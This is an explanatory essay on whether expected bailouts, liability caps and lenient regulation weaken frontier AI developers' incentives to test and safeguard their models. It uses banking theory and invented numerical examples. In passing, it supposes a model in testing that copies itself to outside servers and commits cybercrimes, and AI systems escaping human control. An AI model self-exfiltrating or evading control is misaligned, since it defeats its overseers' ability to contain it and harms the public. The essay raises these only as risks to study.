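# Moral hazard in AI developers' safety decisions under expected state protection

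## Moral hazard and the kinds of state protection

Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risk, or less care, because someone else will bear part of the loss. The term comes from insurance. A driver whose policy covers theft has less reason to lock the car every night, and the insurer, who cannot check whether it is locked, pays for the additional thefts. Even an honest driver may take less care, because the policy reduces the driver's loss if the car is stolen.

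Banking is the best-known case outside insurance. A bank lends money that it has mostly borrowed, from depositors and others, and its riskier loans earn more interest as long as the borrowers repay. Depositors who fear for their money restrain the bank by asking for higher interest or leaving. Economists use the term "market discipline" for this kind of pressure from anyone who would lose if a firm failed. If depositors expect the state to repay them whatever happens, the pressure weakens and the bank can fund risky loans cheaply. Its owners keep the profit in good years, but the public bears part of the loss in a bad year.

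The same reasoning might apply to frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. A developer that expects the government to save it after an accident, or to leave it alone beforehand, may do less to prevent one. How much less depends on what it would have lost, and how careful it would have been, without state protection.

### Other reasons for low care

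Economists call a cost an externality when it falls on others and never reaches the firm that causes it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AI systems that produce intimate images of people without their consent. The victims bear the psychological and social costs, which the product's price does not include. Moral hazard, in the sense that matters for state protection, requires a transfer, in which an insurer, a law or a government takes over a loss that would otherwise have reached the firm, its owners or its lenders. A plain externality involves no such transfer because the developer never faced the loss.

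Competition also lowers care. A developer that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival, as Bengio and colleagues note, so even a firm that would pay for every dollar of damage has a reason to hurry. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, adds that rivals can benefit from safety research they did not pay for, which weakens each firm's motive to do it. (Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, and his article favours compulsory insurance.)

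Trout also describes overconfidence as a version of the "winner's curse", in which the highest bidder at an auction tends to be whoever most overrated the prize. The company willing to build the most powerful systems fastest is likely to be the one that most underestimates the danger. Founders who think an accident is almost impossible do not consider who would pay for it.

Outsiders can't easily tell these causes from moral hazard, since any of them can produce the same hurried release. But they need different remedies, because the externality, the race and the founders' optimism would remain even if a government could rule out all rescues.

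### Limited liability and the judgment-proof firm

Ordinary company law already protects owners from paying for some of the damage their firms do, because limited liability means shareholders can lose no more than they invested. If a company with $1 million of capital does $50 million of damage, its owners lose the $1 million, and the victims and the public bear most of the rest. In *Against Limited Liability*, LoPucki (2026) describes parent companies that run dangerous operations through thinly funded subsidiaries, take the profits as dividends and abandon the subsidiaries after a disaster. He lists AI among the technologies likely to make the problem worse.

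LoPucki wants to abolish limited liability for accident claims, and his account is one-sided. But the effect of limited liability on care is much less controversial than his remedy. Hansmann and Kraakman (1991), in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*, observe that lawyers and economists generally agree that it encourages excessive risk, and that its defenders accept this because it helps companies raise capital. Their own analysis starts from a company with a single owner. She spends too little on precautions, and she may enter a hazardous business that benefits her even though its costs to society exceed its benefits. Borrowing makes the problem worse. In a US bankruptcy, accident victims are paid after secured lenders and share what remains with the other creditors, so a company that runs on debt leaves less for the people it has hurt.

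A firm is judgment-proof when the harm it causes exceeds its assets, so that it cannot pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out what this does to care. Let *x* be the cost of care, *p*(*x*) the chance of an accident, which falls as *x* rises, *L* the harm, and *y* the injurer's assets. Society does best with the level of care that minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*)*L*.

Suppose the law makes the injurer pay whether or not it was at fault. If it has fewer assets than the harm and is indifferent to risk as such, it minimises

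*x* + *p*(*x*)*y*

instead, because *y* is the most that anyone can take from it. Shavell's example is an injurer with $30,000 who faces a liability of $100,000 and treats it as one of $30,000. A precaution that cut the chance of the accident by one percentage point would then be worth $1,000 to society and $300 to the injurer, who would refuse to pay $500 for it. On a larger scale, an electricity company with $100 million of assets might build a nuclear plant that could do billions in damage, and then also spend too little on running it safely.

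The gap narrows under a negligence rule, where an injurer who took proper care owes nothing. Shavell shows that under this rule some injurers who could not pay for the full harm will still take the efficient level of care, though those with few enough assets will not. Bengio and colleagues report that it remains unclear how well existing liability law fits AI harms that are hard to trace to a particular design choice, so the rule's effect on AI developers is uncertain.

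Large AI companies are not necessarily judgment-proof. Trout judged that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could meet a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. Smaller firms such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not, and OpenAI and Anthropic would have depended on investors' willingness to put in more money. These judgments rest on finances from 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic have since grown several times larger, so it would take a larger liability to bankrupt them now, though a catastrophe could still be large enough. Owners also have a reason to be careful beyond the firm's current assets, because they would lose its charter value, the future profit that disappears if the firm fails or regulators shut it down.

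All of this holds even without state protection. When an injurer does expect protection, the same amount of support can affect care quite differently, depending on whose loss it covers. If Shavell's injurer expects the state to give back $20,000 of the $30,000 it would lose in an accident, the precaution's value to the injurer falls from $300 to $100. If the state instead pays the victims the $70,000 that the injurer could never have paid, the precaution is still worth $300, because the injurer was never going to bear that loss.

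### Who is spared which loss

State protection comes in at least five forms.

| Form | Who is spared | Which loss | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bailout | Lenders, and sometimes owners and managers | Loans, shares and jobs that would go in a bankruptcy | After an accident or other shock |
| Relief to victims, emergency response | Victims; also the firm, where it would otherwise have paid | Injury, damage and the cost of containing the accident | After |
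| Favourable loans and contracts | The firm and its owners | Lost sales and dearer credit | Mostly after |
| Cap on liability | The firm, its owners and its insurers | Damages above the cap | Set in law before, felt after |
| Regulatory forbearance | The firm | The cost and delay of safety duties; later, penalties or closure | Mostly before |

A bailout is state money or credit that saves a failing firm, or its owners or creditors, from loss. Often no law promises one. If owners or lenders expect one anyway, economists call this an implicit guarantee.

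Expected public relief after a disaster can also reduce care beforehand, an effect known as charity hazard. Trout stresses that this does not require a bailout, because emergency services, payments to victims, and cheap loans or contracts that help an industry recover all reduce the costs to the firm responsible. He briefly discusses the 2010 *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill, in which the companies relied on the government's emergency response and funds, but the government seems to have recovered most of the money. This suggests that firms keep much of their incentive to take care when the state later recovers the cost of relief from them.

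A cap on liability, unlike a bailout, is set in advance, so a firm doesn't have to guess whether it will be protected. Victims' losses above the cap go unpaid unless the state covers them. Under an indemnity, the state promises to pay claims in the firm's place, as the United States did for nuclear plant operators under the Price-Anderson Act. Explicit promises like these weaken incentives, but they can also increase the supply of private insurance. In Trout's account, the nuclear scheme and a later one for terrorism risk did so because insurers would commit their own money once they knew the limit of their exposure.

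Regulatory forbearance is a regulator's choice not to apply or enforce a restraint that the rules or the risk would call for. Unlike the other kinds of state protection, it makes care optional rather than paying for damage. A developer that expected to bear the whole cost of an accident might take the same care anyway, so forbearance becomes dangerous when externalities, competition or limited liability have already given the firm reason to take less. A regulator can also forbear after an accident by deciding not to close the firm, which preserves its charter value.

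### "Too big to fail" and the promise not to rescue

The phrase "too big to fail" entered common use with the rescue of Continental Illinois, a Chicago bank and one of the largest in the United States. According to Federal Reserve History's *Continental Illinois*, the bank had grown fast on oil and gas loans, many of them bought from a reckless Oklahoma lender that failed in 1982. Federal insurance covered only about 15 percent of its liabilities. When large depositors began withdrawing their money in May 1984, the bank lost about 30 percent of its funding in ten days. At least 180 other banks had substantial sums at stake in it. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures US bank deposits, guaranteed all the bank's creditors. This included depositors above the official limit of $100,000, according to Marketplace's *The history of too big to fail* (2023).

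At a congressional hearing that autumn, the chief regulator of national banks, Todd Conover, admitted that the government had no way to manage the failure of the largest banks. Congressman Stewart McKinney replied, "We have a new kind of bank. It is called too big to fail." He was probably not the first to use the phrase.

The rescue protected Continental's creditors, but its shareholders lost their investment and its managers lost their jobs. The R Street Institute, a US think tank, therefore calls it a bailout of the bank's creditors. *Managing the Crisis*, the FDIC's history of the period, records that regulators closed most of the banks in this category, and that shareholders generally lost everything while uninsured depositors lost nothing. This sort of protection can still encourage risk through the cheap funding described above, but it gives owners no reason to want their bank to fail.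 The expectation of protection extended beyond Continental. According to the R Street Institute, Conover told Congress that the government would not currently let any of the 11 largest banks fail.

A government that dislikes this result could announce that it will never rescue anyone, but few would believe it. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, explain why with the example of houses on a flood plain. The government would prefer that nobody built there, and people would stay away if they were sure it would never build dams and levees. But people know that once the houses are there, protecting them becomes the government's best choice, so they build the houses and the government then builds the levees. This is called the commitment problem. The government makes a sensible choice at each step and still ends up with the outcome it wanted to avoid, even if its officials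 are neither weak nor corrupt. In the example, a law against building on the plain would have kept it empty, because it would have restrained people before anyone took the risk.

Banking law shows how hard it is to keep a promise of no bailouts. Congress tried to end "too big to fail" in 1991 and again in 2010, but Wall (2016), in *Notes from the Vault*, found that many still doubted it had succeeded. The 1991 law itself made an exception that let officials protect uninsured creditors to preserve financial stability if the FDIC's board, the Federal Reserve Board and the Treasury secretary agreed. In 2023 the FDIC again covered some uninsured depositors.

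A state can partly limit moral hazard by refusing to say whether or when it would rescue a firm, a policy known as constructive ambiguity, or by offering conditional support, which comes with duties or losses for the firm, its managers or its owners. Trout points out that a serious AI accident could also bring a regulatory backlash, and a firm that expects one has less reason to count on generous state support.

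### Safety risk at an AI developer

A bank takes more risk by making worse loans, while an AI developer takes more safety risk by shortening the tests on a new model, weakening the safeguards against misuse and malfunction, releasing the model earlier or more widely, or using it more freely inside the company. Internal use is easy to overlook. Bengio and colleagues note that leading developers have internal systems more capable than anything they sell. In one of Trout's hypothetical accidents, a model still in testing copies itself to outside servers and commits major cybercrimes.

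Many developers have published a safety framework, a set of rules for the tests and safeguards their models need at each level of risk. Under a typical rule, if a model could meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon, the company will add stronger security, monitoring and limits on use. Bengio and colleagues found that outside checks on whether companies follow these rules were still limited in early 2026, so companies could loosen them quietly.

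The most serious of these dangers are tail risks, which are small chances of a very large loss. A company that cuts two weeks of testing always saves that time and usually suffers no harm, so reduced care can continue for years before an accident reveals it.

It is still disputed whether expected state protection makes developers less careful. One view is that a developer that counts on rescue will take more safety risk, much as a guaranteed bank takes more credit risk. Another is that the comparison with banks fails, because in a catastrophe a developer's founders, staff and investors would suffer losses that no rescue could reverse. A third is that lenient regulation is the greater danger, because an unrestrained developer can take the risk whether or not anyone would rescue it afterwards.

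## The case that expected rescue makes developers less careful

The view that expected rescue makes AI developers careless comes from banking. According to *Bailouts and Systemic Insurance*, a paper on bank rescues, shareholders and managers who expect support believe they can pass losses on to the taxpayer. This reasoning doesn't depend on loans, so it could also apply to a developer that releases a model early.

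The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) applied the argument to AI. It warned that critical sectors could come to depend on a few AI companies, partly because training costs push start-ups to partner with larger firms or sell to them. Governments tend to protect companies whose failure would threaten the economy or national security, for example by forgiving their debts or bailing them out. According to the report, companies with this protection may take excessive risks or "cut corners on safety standards".

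They added that the evidence for this effect "remains mixed", citing Pernell and Jung (2024), *Rethinking Moral Hazard*, which found that US banks' exposure to government protection was more often associated with less risk-taking than with more. The passage contains no evidence about AI developers, and the authors noted elsewhere in the chapter that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking.

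### When the state would have to step in

Trout develops the argument in more detail, as a case of charity hazard. He describes the state as society's insurer of last resort, because it cannot credibly promise to let a critical industry collapse or to refuse disaster victims help. Governments often charge nothing for this insurance.

Charity hazard can affect frontier AI developers only if two conditions hold. First, an AI disaster would have to be large enough to force an emergency government response. Trout considers this condition met until researchers can rule out more of the catastrophes that experts warn about. His examples are criminals using AI to make biological weapons or other weapons of mass destruction, and AI agents killing many people or disabling critical infrastructure, either on a criminal's orders or because their operators lost control of them.

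Second, people would have to see the industry as so important to the economy or national security that the government would prop it up after such a shock. Trout thinks this is increasingly likely because US administrations of both parties have come to treat AI as critical.

The first condition is weaker than it looks, because a government can respond to an emergency without saving the company. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), on compensation for cross-border AI harms, raises the same concern that state-backed schemes could leave the public with the losses while profits stay private. But it argues that a government that delayed or declined to intervene after an AI incident might face less severe or urgent consequences than in a pandemic or a financial crisis. If an AI agent shut down a power grid, officials would have to restore electricity at once, but they could take months to decide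 what should happen to the developer.

The second condition concerns the whole industry, but governments usually rescue individual firms. A government that needs AI might still let a developer fail if rivals could take over its staff, computers and customers. Trout himself calls for more research on how often states give such help after disasters for which someone is clearly responsible.

### A worked example

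Suppose a developer is deciding whether to spend several more months testing a model. If its owners care only about money and are indifferent to risk as such, they will pay for the tests when

*c* < *d* × *B*,

where *c* is the cost of the precaution, *d* is the amount by which it lowers the probability of an accident, and *B* is the loss the owners would bear if the accident happened. State protection lowers *B*.

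The figures that follow are invented. The tests cost $2 billion and lower the probability of a catastrophic accident by 0.5 percentage points. The accident would do $1,000 billion of harm to other people, and the developer would be liable for all of it. Its owners' shares are worth $600 billion, which is the most they can lose. (For a sense of scale, Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, puts the cost of the 2024 CrowdStrike computer outage at some tens of billions of dollars worldwide, and that of the coronavirus pandemic at roughly $16 trillion for the United States alone.)

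| Whose loss counts | Loss in an accident | Value of the precaution | Worth $2 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society | $1,000 billion | $5 billion | Yes |
| Owners who expect no rescue | $600 billion | $3 billion | Yes |
| Owners who expect to keep half their equity | $300 billion | $1.5 billion | No |

By skipping the tests, owners who expect a rescue save a certain $2 billion and increase their expected losses by $1.5 billion, for an expected gain of $0.5 billion. Society gives up $5 billion of expected benefit to save $2 billion.

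In this example, the rescue changes the decision only for precautions that cost between $1.5 billion and $3 billion. Owners would pay for a cheaper one even if they expected the rescue. They would refuse a $4 billion precaution even with no prospect of rescue, although it would be worth $5 billion to society, because limited liability already spares them $400 billion of the harm (Shavell's judgment-proof problem). An outsider who saw the developer refuse the $4 billion precaution would therefore be wrong to blame an expected bailout.

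By the same arithmetic, relief to victims works like a bailout when it replaces money the developer's owners would have lost. Suppose the state pays the victims $700 billion and never seeks repayment from the developer. The first $400 billion covers harm that the developer could not have paid for, so it makes no difference to the owners. The other $300 billion replaces money they would have lost, leaving them as well off as if the state had saved half their equity. Government contracts that restored $300 billion of the company's value would have the same effect, as long as the original owners still held the shares.

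Some rescues save only the lenders, as at Continental Illinois, where the shareholders lost their investment. Suppose the developer has also borrowed $100 billion, all of which its lenders would lose in an accident. If the lenders could observe the testing, they would accept about $0.5 billion less in interest from a developer that did it, which would raise the value of testing to the owners from $3 billion to $3.5 billion. A state guarantee for the lenders would remove this discount but leave the other $3 billion of incentive, so the owners would still pay for the tests. Protecting lenders reduces care much more at a bank, which borrows most of its money.

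The example leaves out any penalty a regulator might impose before an accident, and losses no rescue could repair, such as the owners' deaths. Either would give the owners more reason to pay for the tests.

### A guarantee as a put option

A put option is the right to sell something at a fixed price, whatever its market price. A farmer with the right to sell wheat at $200 a tonne still gets $200 if the market price falls to $150, and can sell at the market price if it rises to $300. The option is worth more when the price of wheat swings more, because the farmer keeps the gains and passes on the losses.

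Merton (1977), in *An Analytic Derivation of the Cost of Deposit Insurance and Loan Guarantees*, showed that a guarantee of a bank's debts works in the same way. When the bank's assets are worth less than it owes, its owners in effect sell them to the guarantor for the full amount of the debt. If *D* is the debt and *V* is the value of the assets, the guarantor pays *D* − *V* when that is positive and nothing otherwise. Economists can therefore price the guarantee with the standard option-pricing formula. The Kansas City Fed's *A Method for Estimating the Price of Stablecoin Insurance* explains that the formula's inputs include the value of the underlying asset and its volatility, meaning how widely that value swings.

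Another invented example shows why this rewards risk. A bank owes $100 million and can choose between two sets of loans. The safe loans will certainly be worth $110 million, which leaves the owners $10 million. The risky loans have an equal chance of being worth $150 million or $70 million, so on average they are also worth $110 million.

Without a guarantee, lenders who understood the risk would demand $130 million from a bank that chose the risky loans, because half the time they would get back only $70 million. The owners would then keep $20 million half the time, or $10 million on average, and would gain nothing by taking the risk. With a guarantee, the lenders accept $100 million. The owners keep $50 million half the time, or $25 million on average, and the extra $15 million comes from the guarantor. The owners would even prefer loans with an equal chance of being worth $140 million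 or $40 million, which are worse on average than the safe ones, because they would still keep $20 million on average.

For the AI developer in the earlier example, a rescue that saves half the equity is like a put option on its shares. After an accident the shares would be worth nothing, and the state would in effect buy them for $300 billion. Skipping the tests makes an accident more likely, which raises the option's value by $1.5 billion. That gain plus the $2 billion saved on testing is more than the $3 billion of expected losses on the shares.

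If the state charged for the option, and charged $1.5 billion more when the developer skipped the tests, the owners would go back to testing. Trout observes that governments struggle to set such prices. The US flood insurance programme has had trouble with pricing, and the federal schemes for nuclear accidents and terrorism charged roughly flat rates that did not rise with the risk. He cites evidence of moral hazard among insurers under the terrorism scheme, compared with similar schemes in other developed countries. An implicit guarantee is worse in this respect because the state charges nothing for it.

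The option account also implies that owners should gamble most when their firm is close to failure and they have little left to lose. Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz tested this in *How Important is Moral Hazard for Distressed Banks?*, using two periods that included financial crises, 1985–1994 and 2005–2014. On average, distressed banks reduced both their borrowing and their measurable risk. This suggests that other forces can outweigh the incentive Merton identified, though it doesn't refute his pricing of guarantees. Ben-David and colleagues mention charter value, regulation and managers' incentives.

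### How protection could increase care

A guarantee can also make a firm more valuable, which gives its owners more to lose. Brandao-Marques, Correa and Sapriza (2013), in *International evidence on government support and risk taking in the banking sector*, treat this gain in charter value as a second effect of support, alongside weaker market discipline. In the worked example, suppose that investors' confidence in state backing raised the value of the developer's shares from $600 billion to $900 billion. Owners who expected to keep half would now lose $450 billion in an accident. The tests would be worth $2.25 billion to them, so they would pay the $2 billion. However, Brandao-Marques and colleagues found that government support went with more risk-taking among the banks in their sample, so the gain in charter value does not seem to have outweighed the weaker market discipline.

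Protection can also help a careful firm that might otherwise fail because of someone else's mistake. *Bailouts and Systemic Insurance* argues that a bank has less reason to monitor its loans if contagion could ruin it however well it manages them, and that a state that removes this danger may restore the reason. AI developers may face a similar problem. Trout warns that one serious accident could ruin the whole industry's reputation, as Three Mile Island did for American nuclear power. A developer that expected to lose its business through a rival's accident would have less to gain from being careful itself. The state could improve its incentives by helping the developers that were not at fault, but only if it could be trusted not to help the one that was.

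Pernell and Jung explain the pattern they found in banks differently. They argue that pressure to make profits can drive firms to take risks, and that government protection relieves this pressure. The idea may fit AI start-ups well. Trout draws on a model in which firms that mainly fear going bankrupt through low profits spend even less on preventing accidents than limited liability alone would predict. He thinks many AI start-ups are in this position, because they lose money quickly and fear falling behind competitors more than a rare catastrophe. A state promise to cover commercial losses might therefore give such a company time to test its models properly, but a promise to save it after an accident would still weaken its reason to do so.

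### What managers know, believe and want

The worked example assumes that the people who decide on a precaution know the state might rescue the company, believe that it would, and want what the owners want.

Some senior managers have thought about state support. In November 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, raised the idea of a federal "backstop" in a newspaper interview, and the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon backed away from it. But Friar was talking about OpenAI's finances, and a manager who hopes for financial help may not expect help after a catastrophe that the company caused. In *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, Leicht doubts that a bailout was ever likely.

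How likely owners must think a rescue is before they skip a precaution depends on the precaution. If a rescue would save half their equity, the owners in the example will skip the $2 billion tests only if they think the chance of rescue is above two in three. Few well-informed owners are likely to be that confident. But they would skip a $2.9 billion precaution, which is barely worth taking even without protection, if they thought the chance was 7 percent. Even a small chance of rescue can therefore reduce care, though mainly by leading owners to drop precautions they were already close to rejecting.

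The assumption about what managers want is the least secure. Trout cites research on hazardous organisations which finds that managers hold their posts for a few years and answer to investors every quarter, so they have little reason to prevent very rare accidents. A manager who counts only half of the reduction in risk, because the rest would come after she has left, would value the tests at $1.5 billion and refuse to pay for them even with no rescue in prospect. A founder who thinks the tests would lower the probability of an accident by only 0.05 percentage points would value them at $0.3 billion and also refuse. Both are careless, but not because they expect a rescue, so ruling one out would not change either decision.

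Trout suspects that Altman and Elon Musk, who founded the AI developer xAI, would not behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of a major accident. If he is right, protecting some of their companies' money may not make them much less careful either. When Trout summarised his research in 2026, he did not include expected bailouts among his five reasons why AI companies take too little care, although he did note that taxpayers might have to pay when a company could not.

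Expected rescue could still increase risk through investors, even if managers never thought about it. Leicht argues that OpenAI benefits more from seeming too big to fail than it would from an actual bailout, partly because the impression reassures potential large investors. Cheaper funding lets a developer train and release more models. Even if it tested each one as carefully as before, more models would mean more chances of an accident.

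## The case that the comparison with banks fails

A state can cover a bank's losses because they are financial. It could not restore an AI developer's lost customers if an engineered pandemic killed a large part of humanity or AI systems permanently escaped human control, and the state itself might not survive. Owners who fear such an accident therefore have no reason to count on a bailout.

This is one of four reasons to doubt that expected rescue affects AI developers as it affects banks. The others concern how developers raise money, how they compete, and how state protection changes a company's value.

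### Losses that no state could reverse

In the worked example, owners who expected a rescue to save half of their $600 billion of equity skipped $2 billion of tests that would have cut the probability of an accident by 0.5 percentage points. If no state could reverse the accident, a rescue could save none of their equity. The tests would again be worth $3 billion to the owners, who would pay for them. The owners may value the tests even more than that, because the accident could also kill them.

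Most precautions guard against more than one kind of accident, though. A test of whether a model can help a novice make a biological weapon might prevent an attack that kills a thousand people or one that kills a billion. Let *u* be the part of the reduction in risk that comes from preventing irreversible accidents, and suppose the owners expect to keep half their equity after any other kind. The tests are then worth

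0.005 × [*u* × $600 billion + (1 − *u*) × $300 billion] = $1.5 billion + *u* × $1.5 billion

to them. This exceeds the $2 billion cost when *u* is more than one third. Owners who worry mainly about extinction would therefore test, but owners who worry mainly about a large cyberattack would not. Expected rescue does most damage to precautions against large but survivable accidents.

A developer that takes less care to prevent survivable accidents may also be less able to prevent the worst ones, since the same staff and many of the same tests guard against both. Trout expects efforts to prevent lesser catastrophes to also reduce the risk of human extinction, which insurers cannot cover, to the extent that the two risks are correlated. By the same reasoning, a developer that let its testing decline because it expected help after a cyberattack would be less prepared for something worse. The link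 would be weaker if the worst accidents needed safeguards of their own, such as methods for controlling systems far more capable than people.

Fear of extinction does not guarantee care either. Trout collects public statements by the heads of AI companies. In 2023 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent. Altman described the worst case as "lights out" for everyone. Both kept building more capable systems. Trout thinks such leaders believe that whoever wins the race to human-level AI will in effect decide humanity's fate. A founder who believes this and expects a rival to build the same system anyway may conclude that holding back would make nobody safer.

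Even a founder without such beliefs can lose only her own life, while the accident could kill billions. Her loss is capped, much as the loss of Shavell's judgment-proof injurer is capped by his assets. She could therefore spend too little on preventing extinction even if she expected no bailout.

### Who watches a firm that borrows little

State guarantees make banks less careful largely because lenders stop monitoring them. Frontier AI developers have relied more on shareholders than on lenders for funding, and shareholders are the first to lose their money when a company fails.

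Cordella, Dell'Ariccia and Marquez (2016), in *Government Guarantees, Transparency, and Bank Risk-taking*, offer a model that makes the contrast precise. A bank chooses how closely to monitor its loans, and closer monitoring raises the probability *q* that they succeed. Success returns *R*, failure returns nothing, and the monitoring costs ½*cq*², where *c* is a constant. If the owners supplied all the money, they maximise

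*qR* − ½*cq*²

and choose *q* = *R*/*c*, which is also the best level for society. Now suppose the bank has borrowed and must repay a fixed sum *F*, but only if the loans succeed. The owners gain *R* − *F* from success instead of *R*, so they choose the lower level (*R* − *F*)/*c*. Lenders can correct this if they see how carefully the bank monitors and lower their interest rate when it takes more care.

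The same is true in the worked example. Suppose the developer replaces half of its $600 billion of shares with loans, and an accident would wipe out both the loans and the remaining shares.

| Funding | Value of the tests to the owners | Worth $2 billion? |
|---|---|---|
| All shares | $3 billion | Yes |
| Half loans, from lenders who can see the testing | $1.5 billion, plus $1.5 billion in lower interest | Yes |
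| Half loans, from lenders who cannot see it | $1.5 billion | No |
| Half loans, with a state guarantee | $1.5 billion | No |

The guarantee changes the decision only when lenders would otherwise have monitored the testing, so it does not affect a developer without loans. That developer's owners would become less careful only if they expected the state to rescue shareholders, which it did not do at Continental Illinois. If they do expect such a rescue, however, funding the developer with equity does not prevent moral hazard. Cordella and colleagues find that bailing out shareholders always worsens their incentives, regardless of how much the bank borrows.

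Governments may also have less need to rescue a technology company than a bank. The Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires* argues that AI companies can go through ordinary bankruptcy because they do not hold the money people use to pay their bills and do not lend to small businesses. The institute opposes any AI bailout, and its own account of past rescues includes federal loan guarantees for two companies that were not banks, the aircraft maker Lockheed in 1971 and the carmaker Chrysler in 1979.

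The claim that AI developers borrow little is also becoming less true. According to the Open Markets Institute, technology companies funded most of the AI boom from profits and investors' capital until autumn 2025, when they turned to debt. Moltzen (2026) reports in *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout’s Debt Challenge* that debt issued for AI data centres passed $680 billion by October 2026, about five times the total for 2023. The Federal Reserve counts more than $3 trillion of further leases and guarantees that do not appear as debt on the companies' balance sheets. Pension funds, insurers and banks hold much of the debt, so a government might want to protect them even if it cared little about the developers.

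A guarantee for these lenders would not necessarily make models less safe. Many of the loans go to separate companies that own the data centres, as when Meta raised $30 billion of debt for a single site. Someone who lends against a building cares whether the tenant will pay the rent and probably knows little about how the tenant tests its models. Such lenders are in the third row of the table, and a guarantee would move them to the fourth, where the owners' decision is the same. Cordella and colleagues even find that a guarantee can make a bank more careful when few lenders can observe its risks, because cheaper debt leaves the owners with more profit to protect.

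Their result changes when the bank can choose how much to borrow. Equity is expensive, and banks hold it partly because it reassures lenders. Lenders with a guarantee need less reassurance, so the bank replaces equity with debt, which always increases its risk. Regulators can prevent this switch by setting minimum capital levels for banks. They set none for AI developers, so a developer with a state guarantee might not rely on equity for long.

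Equity funding also does not solve the problem of limited liability. In the bank model, every loss falls on somebody who put money into the bank or on the state that guaranteed it. An AI accident would also hurt people who had invested nothing, and the developer's owners would not pay for all of that harm.

### Racing without a guarantee

Competition could lead AI developers to take little care even if nobody expected a rescue. Trout points out that competition rewards some kinds of safety. Customers notice when a chatbot states falsehoods as facts, so a company that fixed the problem would win business, but it would get no such reward for preventing a rare catastrophe.

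Good intentions may not help much. If several developers who want only what is best for humanity each judge for themselves whether a powerful new model is safe to release, the most mistaken of them may release it. The more developers there are, the more likely it is that one of them is badly wrong. Trout calls this the unilateralist's curse, a term he takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and colleagues.

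In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when companies that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them to. The paper appeared in September 2026, the same month Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Altman and other heads of AI companies soon voiced support.

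In their model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from zero to a maximum speed. A safety threshold, which represents the progress of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed fraction *g* of that maximum. Development is safe while both firms stay at or below the threshold. Once the more capable firm passes it, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. Until a disaster happens, a firm developing at full speed raises its own profits at a rate *α* and lowers its rival's at a smaller rate *β*. The model contains no state, no bailout and no victims outside the two firms.

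Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. When the firms race, both always develop at full speed. When they pace, firms that are both at the threshold advance only as fast as the threshold does. If one falls behind, it develops at full speed to catch up, and the leader may slow down or pause to let it. A pattern is an equilibrium if neither firm could gain by being the only one to depart from it.

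The result is simplest when the hazard, meaning the yearly rate at which disasters occur, is a constant *λ* above the threshold:

- If *λ* is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), racing is an equilibrium and lasting pacing is not.
- If *λ* is between (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If *λ* is above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

Some invented figures show where these limits come from. Suppose *α* is 20 percent a year, *β* is 10 percent and *g* is one half. Profits then grow by 10 percent a year if both firms race and by 5 percent if both pace. Racing adds five percentage points of growth, so both firms do better by racing if the hazard is below 5 percent a year.

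When the hazard exceeds 5 percent, both firms would do better by pacing, but each needs the other to cooperate. A firm that is slightly ahead could slow to the safe speed and avoid the danger until its rival caught up, but its growth would fall from 20 percent to 10 percent. If it expects the rival to race regardless, slowing down is worthwhile only when the hazard exceeds 10 percent. Between 5 and 10 percent, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

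Two well-informed firms would race at a hazard of 4 percent, even though a disaster would ruin them both and nobody would save them. So an outsider who saw two developers racing could not conclude that they were counting on a bailout.

The model also shows how a bailout could matter, because the only thing that makes these firms slow down is the fear of losing future profits. Fudenberg and Koh do not consider rescue, so what follows is an inference from their model. Suppose both firms expect that, with probability *s*, the state would rescue them together after a disaster and their profits would continue as before. Only the remaining disasters would end their profits, so the hazard that affects their decisions falls from *λ* to (1 − *s*)*λ*. Fudenberg and Koh prove that a lower hazard favours racing. With the same invented figures, an even chance of rescue has these effects:

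| Hazard per year | Equilibrium with no rescue expected | Hazard to profits with an even chance of rescue | Equilibrium with that chance of rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | Racing | 2% | Racing |
| 9% | Racing or pacing | 4.5% | Racing |
| 12% | Pacing | 6% | Racing or pacing |

At 4 percent, expected rescue changes nothing, because the firms would have raced anyway. At 9 percent, it removes the possibility of pacing. Competition can therefore explain low care on its own or combine with expected rescue to produce it. When the danger is great enough for competitors to hold back, expected rescue could lead them to race again.

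Secrecy makes pacing more fragile. In another version of the model, a firm can see its rival's progress only after a fixed delay, when the rival deploys its new model, so a firm that secretly speeds up can build a lead before the other responds. With the figures above (a 9 percent hazard and a 30 percent annual discount rate on future profits), Fudenberg and Koh's formula implies that pacing can survive a delay of about six years. If the firms expected a rescue after one disaster in three, the hazard to their profits would fall to 6 percent, and pacing would break down once the delay exceeded about ten and a half months.

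This inference depends on the state saving both firms and restoring their profits in full. If only one firm expected help, or if a rescue left both much poorer, the calculation would change.

### When protection gives a firm more to lose

The remaining objection is that state protection might make a developer more careful. Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, linked greater risk-taking by US banks to growing competition, which had reduced their charter value and so left them with less to lose. A guarantee could have the opposite effect by letting a bank borrow cheaply. (However, a column on VoxEU, a site where economists summarise their research, reports that German savings banks took less risk after they lost their guarantees.)

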